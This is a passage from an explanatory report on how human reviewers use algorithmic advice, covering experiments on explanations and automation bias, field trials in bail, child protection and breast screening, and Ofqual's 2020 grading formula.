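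On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's advice and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to average accuracy on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the advice was right and lower it when the advice was wrong.

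Accuracy did not improve significantly when a researcher, rather than LIME, chose which passages to highlight. But 70% of the beer-review participants who saw the researcher's highlights called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A lender that judged explanations by its staff's opinions of them could therefore adopt ones that do not improve accuracy.

Rudin's alternative was to use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on how well people use such models. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible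 or hidden.

People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with a hidden formula, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with prices closer to the national average gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference between the groups, which suggests that reading the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

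These results show that a lay reader can understand a simple model's calculation and still miss a mistake about a particular case. They do not refute Rudin's argument about fidelity.

### Clinicians with wrong advice

Trained professionals might be better at spotting a faulty explanation, especially in their own field. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. Half also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray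 had influenced the model.

Without a model, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, a heatmap should expose this kind of fault. The heatmaps recovered only about two of the lost percentage points, which could be chance. The uncertainty range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

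Other experiments have measured automation bias when people see no explanation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

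| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that the radiologists never rated mammograms without suggestions, so the table cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison, because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Thirty readings are too few to conclude that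 experience fully protects readers, and the mammogram experiment shows that it does not always do so.

Wrong advice may also make people look less carefully. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the typical reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A reviewer who sees "low risk" at the top of a file might skim the pages that contradict it.

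People can have good reasons to change their minds after seeing advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a mammogram's rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence in a rating, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. An organisation that counts how often its reviewers agree with a model cannot tell which of these reasons led them to agree.

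### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Medical images differ in an important way from many decisions about loans or bail, where even an expert cannot see the right answer in the file. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, gave 554 online participants short profiles of criminal defendants. The task was to estimate the probability that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested or fail to appear in court. The researchers scored each estimate as follows:

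score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or failed to appear and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% for a defendant who did neither scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

Participants averaged 0.756 on their own and 0.786 when they saw a model's risk score. The model alone averaged 0.807, so most participants would have done better by copying it. Participants could not tell how accurate the model was on the defendants they saw. Those who were more confident in their own estimates tended to do worse.

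Participants also gave the risk score different weight for Black and white defendants, although the model did not use race. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it, its weight was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The participants added a racial disparity that would not have shown up in a test of the model alone.

Advice can change people's priorities too. In another online experiment, showing a risk score to people simulating government loan decisions made them more reluctant to take risks, so they granted less aid. Better predictions of default do not determine how much risk a public programme should accept.

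### Combining the results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If participants' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 would mean a difference of 2.3 points.

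| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust advice about it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and equally accurate AI for two tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

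Neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference across the 106 experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to both and more to how to divide a task between people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as a human reviewer does.

More capable AI has not removed the gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analysed 420 papers on generative AI, including language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a small sample.

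This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But as Bansal and colleagues had pointed out, these gains can increase simply because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. The explanations also may not have caused the gains, since experiments with and without them differed in other ways.

Wrong or biased advice from language models can affect decisions about individuals too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) in which biased hiring recommendations changed people's decisions. Fluent, confident wording might make such advice harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

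### Ways to improve reliance

The best-supported remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the advice. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), with 1,156 participants who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed borrowers. The table shows average scores on the same scale as before.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
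|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Risk score after making their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score, then the actual outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Risk score by itself, without a person | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging first also reduced the racial disparity. Among people who saw the risk score straight away, estimates deviated upwards from it by 2.3 percentage points more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among people who judged first, the difference was 0.6 points. Part of the benefit came from practice. Even before they saw a borrower's risk score, people in the judging-first group averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw one, presumably because they had learned from the scores for earlier borrowers.

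Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw a similar effect in their third experiment. Participants who estimated all the apartment prices before they were shown a model with a visible formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate experiments. In a working system, judging first would mean reading every file before opening the model's result, so automation would save much less time.

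Some of Green and Chen's participants saw explanations of which facts had raised or lowered the risk score, but their estimates were no more accurate than those of people who saw the score alone. With borrowers, people who saw explanations relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but with defendants, they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

Showing people the outcome of each case made their estimates worse here. A borrower with a 20% risk of default usually repays, and people can mistake the repayment for proof that the risk was zero. Participants who assessed borrowers estimated a 0% risk nearly three times as often after seeing their first outcome.

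Feedback can have better effects in other tasks. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = +0.30). When they received explanations without feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

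The positive figure is uncertain, with a range from −0.18 to +0.48, and none of the ten papers compared people who received feedback with people who did not. After each case, Bansal and colleagues told participants whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve their average accuracy. A loan officer gets less feedback than these participants did, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

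Evidence on showing people the model's confidence is mixed. Participants in the beer-review experiment did better than either people or the model alone when they saw the model's advice and confidence, but every group that received advice also saw the confidence figure, so its effect can't be separated from that of the advice. Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting arguments for the alternative answer whenever the model was unsure. This made people agree with the model less often in those cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

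General warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The note about the odd apartment worked better, perhaps because it identified the case to examine. The mammogram experiment's lead author has suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions and teaching them how the system reasons, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but the experiment tested neither idea.

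### When explanations helped

Some experiments report benefits from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. Both they and the AI were initially wrong about some reports, and an explanation of the AI's prediction led them to the correct answer. The researchers think the explanations made people reconsider their own judgments.

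Book reviews were an exception in the work of Bansal and colleagues. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation were right about 5% more often than people who saw only the confidence figure. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and learned to be careful. In both cases, participants could check the advice against a text in front of them. A loan officer can do the same if an explanation cites a missed payment that the bank statements contradict, but not if it cites a statistical pattern among thousands of borrowers.

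Other reported successes are weaker evidence of appropriate reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people accept everything would have looked like an improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a more informative experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing an AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

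Explanations might also have a lasting effect on the user's own skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) supports explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. Such explanations could help train reviewers even if they did not improve the decisions reviewers made while using them.

### Understanding and fairness for the person affected

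A person who receives a refusal usually has no training and sees only one decision. The same review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual explanations produced better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than LIME and another attribution method. This supports using counterfactuals to communicate decisions, but trust is a benefit only when the decision is sound. People who find an explanation satisfying could be less likely to challenge a mistake.

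The apartment experiments measure understanding more directly, since participants had to predict the model's output. Lay people did this best with a visible formula and only two features. They found it much harder with eight visible features, even though the formula still consisted of simple additions. A published score with twelve criteria, like SCHUFA's, may therefore be hard to understand even if its arithmetic is simple.

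People's sense of fairness can also depend on who they think made the decision. In an online experiment on loan repayment, participants rated identical predictions as less fair and less interpretable when they believed a statistical model had made them than when they believed an analyst had. Surveying applicants about fairness would therefore be a poor way to test whether an explanation describes the model correctly or whether the decision was right.

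None of these experiments asked people to find an error in a decision about themselves. Applicants know their own payment history and have a strong reason to check it, so they might do better than the participants. But, as in the invented loan example, they can use that knowledge only if the explanation mentions the incorrect fact.

### What volunteers and artificial cases cannot show

Most of the participants in the apartment, review and risk-score experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars and were not responsible for anyone's loan or freedom. In the 2026 meta-analysis, such workers gained less from AI than other participants. Judges and loan officers might take more care, or they might defer to a model because they have hundreds of files to finish. Even the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment answered a web survey, as the medical news site MDedge notes, and were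 younger than average.

The experiments are also short. Berger and colleagues found that the typical one was a single session of 30 cases without practice. Someone who uses the same system for a year may learn its weaknesses or gradually stop checking it, and a single session cannot show which happens.

Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so they often include more than a working system would produce. After the first ten mammograms, the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the rest. If a real system is wrong once in a hundred cases, its users have far fewer chances to discover that it makes mistakes, and the experiment may underestimate their trust in it. Real mistakes may also be harder to notice than invented ones, or easier because they contradict other evidence in the file.

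Experiments that use only cases with known outcomes leave out some of the decisions that matter most. Green and Chen could use only borrowers who had received loans and defendants whom courts had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done. Their participants also received the same seven facts about each borrower as the model. Experiments that give people and models the same information cannot measure the value of extra evidence that a human reviewer may be able to get in practice, for example by phoning the applicant, accepting a corrected bank statement or reading a student's earlier drafts.

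## Records and field trials of human review in working systems

Laboratory experiments reproduce little of the responsibility, long experience and outside information that officials bring to real cases, so researchers also study working systems. They analyse past records or run field trials that randomly assign which real cases come with a model's advice.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

To judge an override, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, and they usually know this for only some cases. A court finds out whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

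Suppose a model recommends releasing 80 defendants. The judge jails 10 of them and releases the other 70, of whom 14 miss court or commit a new crime. Following the model would have led to misconduct by between 14 and 24 of the 80, or 17.5% to 30%, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved. With real records, the range can be too wide to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large American city. The share of judges who did worse than the model could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all, some or none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

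The way the court assigns cases made a more precise answer possible. Judges work in rotation, so those on the same kind of shift receive similar defendants on average. Some judges release far more people than others, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for released defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed.

Among defendants with low risk scores, for example, judges who release 80% might see misconduct by 16% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% might see 18%. The method assumes that this trend continues to a release rate of 100%, which gives an estimated misconduct rate of 20% if the court released every low-scoring defendant. Repeating this for different score cut-offs gives the model's misconduct rate at different release rates. Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the model at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would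 not count as a mistake.

### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. Staff who don't want to investigate a report in the highest-risk category need a supervisor's approval.

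A software fault sometimes replaced facts about a family with zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. When the tool displayed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of cases in which the correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

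Staff were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool placed in the highest-risk category, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake.

These results don't show that staff noticed a fault. Staff had the caller's account and access to the correct records, so even someone who ignored the tool would have agreed more with the correct scores than with the wrong ones. But staff did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that belonged in the highest-risk category, up from 58%.

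In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues examined the same tool's effect on racial disparities by repeating the calculations from their original paper with better data from the county. The table shows the share of children whose cases staff investigated, and the share they would have investigated if they had simply followed the tool.

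| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff kept the tool from widening the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children, but the gap was hardly smaller than before. Following the tool alone would have produced a larger gap, partly because more families would have been investigated overall. The relative difference would also have been larger, with Black children investigated 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times when staff used the tool.

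A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were better for children. In the original paper, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With the new data, staff using the tool were slightly more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate. They also note that the tool's predictions can influence the outcomes used to test them, and that staff were not trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

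Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Judges and managers who override

Angelova and colleagues studied bail records covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12% of a model's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. At the judges' existing release rates, these overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the model, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

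The remaining 10% of judges did better than the model. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, and had similar experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also showed that the less accurate judges paid too much attention to whether a defendant lived in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

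This is strong evidence against assuming that an override corrects a mistake. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best judges, so the court could not use these estimates to decide whose overrides to allow.

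Judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested they had other aims. For example, a judge might give a young offender a shorter sentence despite a high risk of reoffending. A researcher who measures only reoffending would see this as a mistake, even if the judge assessed the risk correctly but gave other considerations more weight. The 2019 version of the paper adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

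Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. This study also lacks outcomes for everyone the managers rejected.

### A risk score at randomly chosen bail hearings

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing the Public Safety Assessment made a judge's bail decisions more accurate. The tool rates defendants on their age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without it. In the field trial, held in Dane County, Wisconsin, whether a judge saw the assessment at a bail hearing was random.

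Random assignment lets researchers compare the number of errors even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and *N* of them would behave well if released without bail. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups.

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 70 | 74 |
| Released, then misconduct | 14 | 15 |
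| Released, then good behaviour | 56 | 59 |
| Bail required unnecessarily | *N* − 56 | *N* − 59 |
| Total errors | *N* − 42 | *N* − 44 |

In this invented example, the assessment prevents two errors per 100 cases, whatever *N* is. In the actual trial, the assessment made no difference to the error rate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and in 25% of those where the judge had. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions.

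Replacing the judge with the tool would have led to more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, especially by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have reduced accuracy.

Angelova and colleagues made a different comparison, so their findings do not necessarily contradict these results. They adjusted the model to each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations without adjusting them. In cases the judge decided without seeing the assessment, the tool recommended cash bail in 36.5%, while the judge required it in 25.2%. A tool that ranks defendants well can still make many errors if its threshold is too strict.

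### A risk score for child-protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial with about 170 child-protection workers in a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills note that the bail trial evaluated only one judge. In the Colorado trial, teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could also see a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

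The researchers measured harm by hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. Hospitals record these visits whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so outcomes were available for both groups of children. When teams had access to the score, a combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers found no clear effect on the number of children who entered foster care.

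Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but no more families overall and no more high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm later, which suggests that the teams got better at recognising families who did not need a visit.

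The model used past records but not the new allegation. Teams' notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which gave teams more time to consider what had changed. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Counting only how often teams followed high scores would not have revealed the improvement.

For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the model decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the model would have done by itself, but this estimate rests on statistical assumptions, unlike the comparison between teams with and without the score.

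The teams knew what kinds of information the model used but did not see an explanation of any individual score. Allegheny County's tool also showed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have helped staff find the fault. But it might also have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the original records.

### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, an AI system determined how much human review each scan received. Two radiologists usually read every scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that in the AI-supported procedure, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas,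 which radiologists saw only after reading the scan without the marks.

The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. The detection results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the two-year follow-up results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

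| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI procedure found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women received a correct all-clear.

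Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, help to show what screening missed. The trial mainly tested whether the AI procedure would lead to at most 20% more of them. The rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the whole range is below the 20% limit, the trial shows that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but the reduction could be due to chance.

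The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most were small and invasive, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes as a sign of real benefit. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) nor deaths from breast cancer. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

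The trial shows that an organisation can reduce human review without finding fewer cancers, at least with an accurate model and experienced reviewers. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans on their own. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial does not support leaving decisions to the AI alone. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest scans to two radiologists.

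### Why the results differ

A reviewer's clearest advantage is probably having information the model lacks, but this helps only when the information is relevant and the reviewer gives it the right weight. Child-protection staff in both counties knew about the new allegation, which could change the meaning of everything in a family's file. The city's bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. The report contained facts left out of the model, such as signs of mental illness, but most judges did not use them well.

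Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious area was cancer, but a bail judge hears only about released defendants who commit crimes and cannot learn which jailed defendants would have behaved well. This one-sided feedback can make decisions worse. In the city's records, after the less accurate judges heard a case in which someone had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in later cases without reducing misconduct.

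Fear of blame may influence judges as much as concern for accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency in borderline cases increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, possibly because judges expected less criticism if they could point to it. More public scrutiny does not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

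A second layer of human review can discourage officials from overriding a tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined a tool that advised immigration officers on detention and stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release.

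Workload could explain some of the differences, but the evidence is weaker. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of cases, far longer than a typical bail hearing, and the score they used may have saved them some searching. Radiologists in MASAI had less work but also gained AI support, so nobody can tell whether having fewer scans to read made them more careful.

The value of review also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, the model had an AUC of only 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance). The Colorado model's AUC was 0.76. Staff have more mistakes to correct when a model is weak, but they also get less help from it.

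Replacing a model with a newer version can again change which cases get more human review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on older scans. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, so a procedure like MASAI's would send more of them to two radiologists. It gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, no more than the earlier version did.

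Reviewers' own skills may change too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Before doctors began using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Other changes in that period could have contributed to the fall. The Allegheny County staff who resisted wrong scores had learned to assess families before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would do as well.

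## Automated grading of exams and essays

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without exams, because the government had cancelled them during the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual adjusted teachers' judgements using each school's past results. Essay-scoring software instead processes an answer that the student wrote, so a student who disputes the mark can ask someone to read the essay again. In 2020 there was no exam answer to read, whereas the child-protection teams and radiologists in the trials discussed above had a family's records or a scan to examine.

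### Grades based on former students

English students usually take A-levels at 18, and many university offers depend on the grades, which run from A* down to E. In 2020 teachers predicted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), accepting the predictions would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. It would also have disadvantaged students at more cautious schools, because some schools were more optimistic than others.

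Except in small classes, the model used the teachers' rankings and ignored their predicted grades. It first calculated the share of a school's students who should reach each grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's former students who reached the grade. *q* is the share of this year's students predicted to reach it, based on their earlier exams and national results, and *p* is the same prediction for the former students. The adjustment *r* is smaller when fewer students have earlier results on record.

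Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 students in a subject. Of its 89 former students, 42.7% got a B or better. With *q* at 43.7%, *p* at 38.3% and *r* at 0.89, the formula gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%. That is 16.6 of the 35 students, which rounds to 17, so the student ranked 17th gets a B and the student ranked 18th gets a C. A final national adjustment could still move students close to a boundary.

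The 18th student might ask what would have led to a B. The table applies Ofqual's formula, without the national adjustment, to several possible changes.

| Change | Predicted share with a B or better | Grade of the 18th student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | C |
| Teachers predict one grade higher for the whole class | 47.5% | C |
| The student's own earlier results are in the top tenth nationally, not the fourth | 49.1% | C |
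| Three more former students got a B | 50.9% | B |
| The student swaps places with the student ranked 17th | 47.5% | B |

A truthful counterfactual explanation for this student could have been that three more Bs among former students would have raised the grade to a B. The student could not have used this to change the grade, since nobody can change former students' results. It does show why the student might object, because a better prediction from the teachers would have made no difference. Only the ranking reflected the teachers' view of this student's work, and moving up a place would have taken the B from a classmate.

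### Small classes

Past results say little about a class of four, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of current students *n* and former students *h*:

N = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/h)

If *N* was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model did not use those grades, and between 5 and 15 it combined them with the formula's results. With 8 current and 24 former students, *N* is 12, so the teachers' grades have a weight of (15 − 12)/10, or 30%. If the teachers predicted a B or better for 75% of the class and the formula gave 50%, the model would use 57.5%.

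Because teachers were generally optimistic, small classes did better. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes by this measure, the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national statistical prediction. In mathematics, where 9% of schools had small classes, it was 0.4 points above. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor acknowledged that this had helped private schools in particular. Ofqual had known about the problem but found no solution. Taylor maintained that the adjustments had still reduced private schools' overall advantage.

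### Appeals and withdrawal

Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers had predicted, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by one grade, which could be enough for a student to lose a university place, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results. At schools with at least ten students in the subject, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But teachers had not ranked their students for Ofqual in 2019, so the tests could not measure the effect of mistakes in the rankings. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports that in one survey, more than a third of sixth-form college principals saw little or no resemblance between the calculated grades and their colleges' past performance, which the model was supposed to reproduce.

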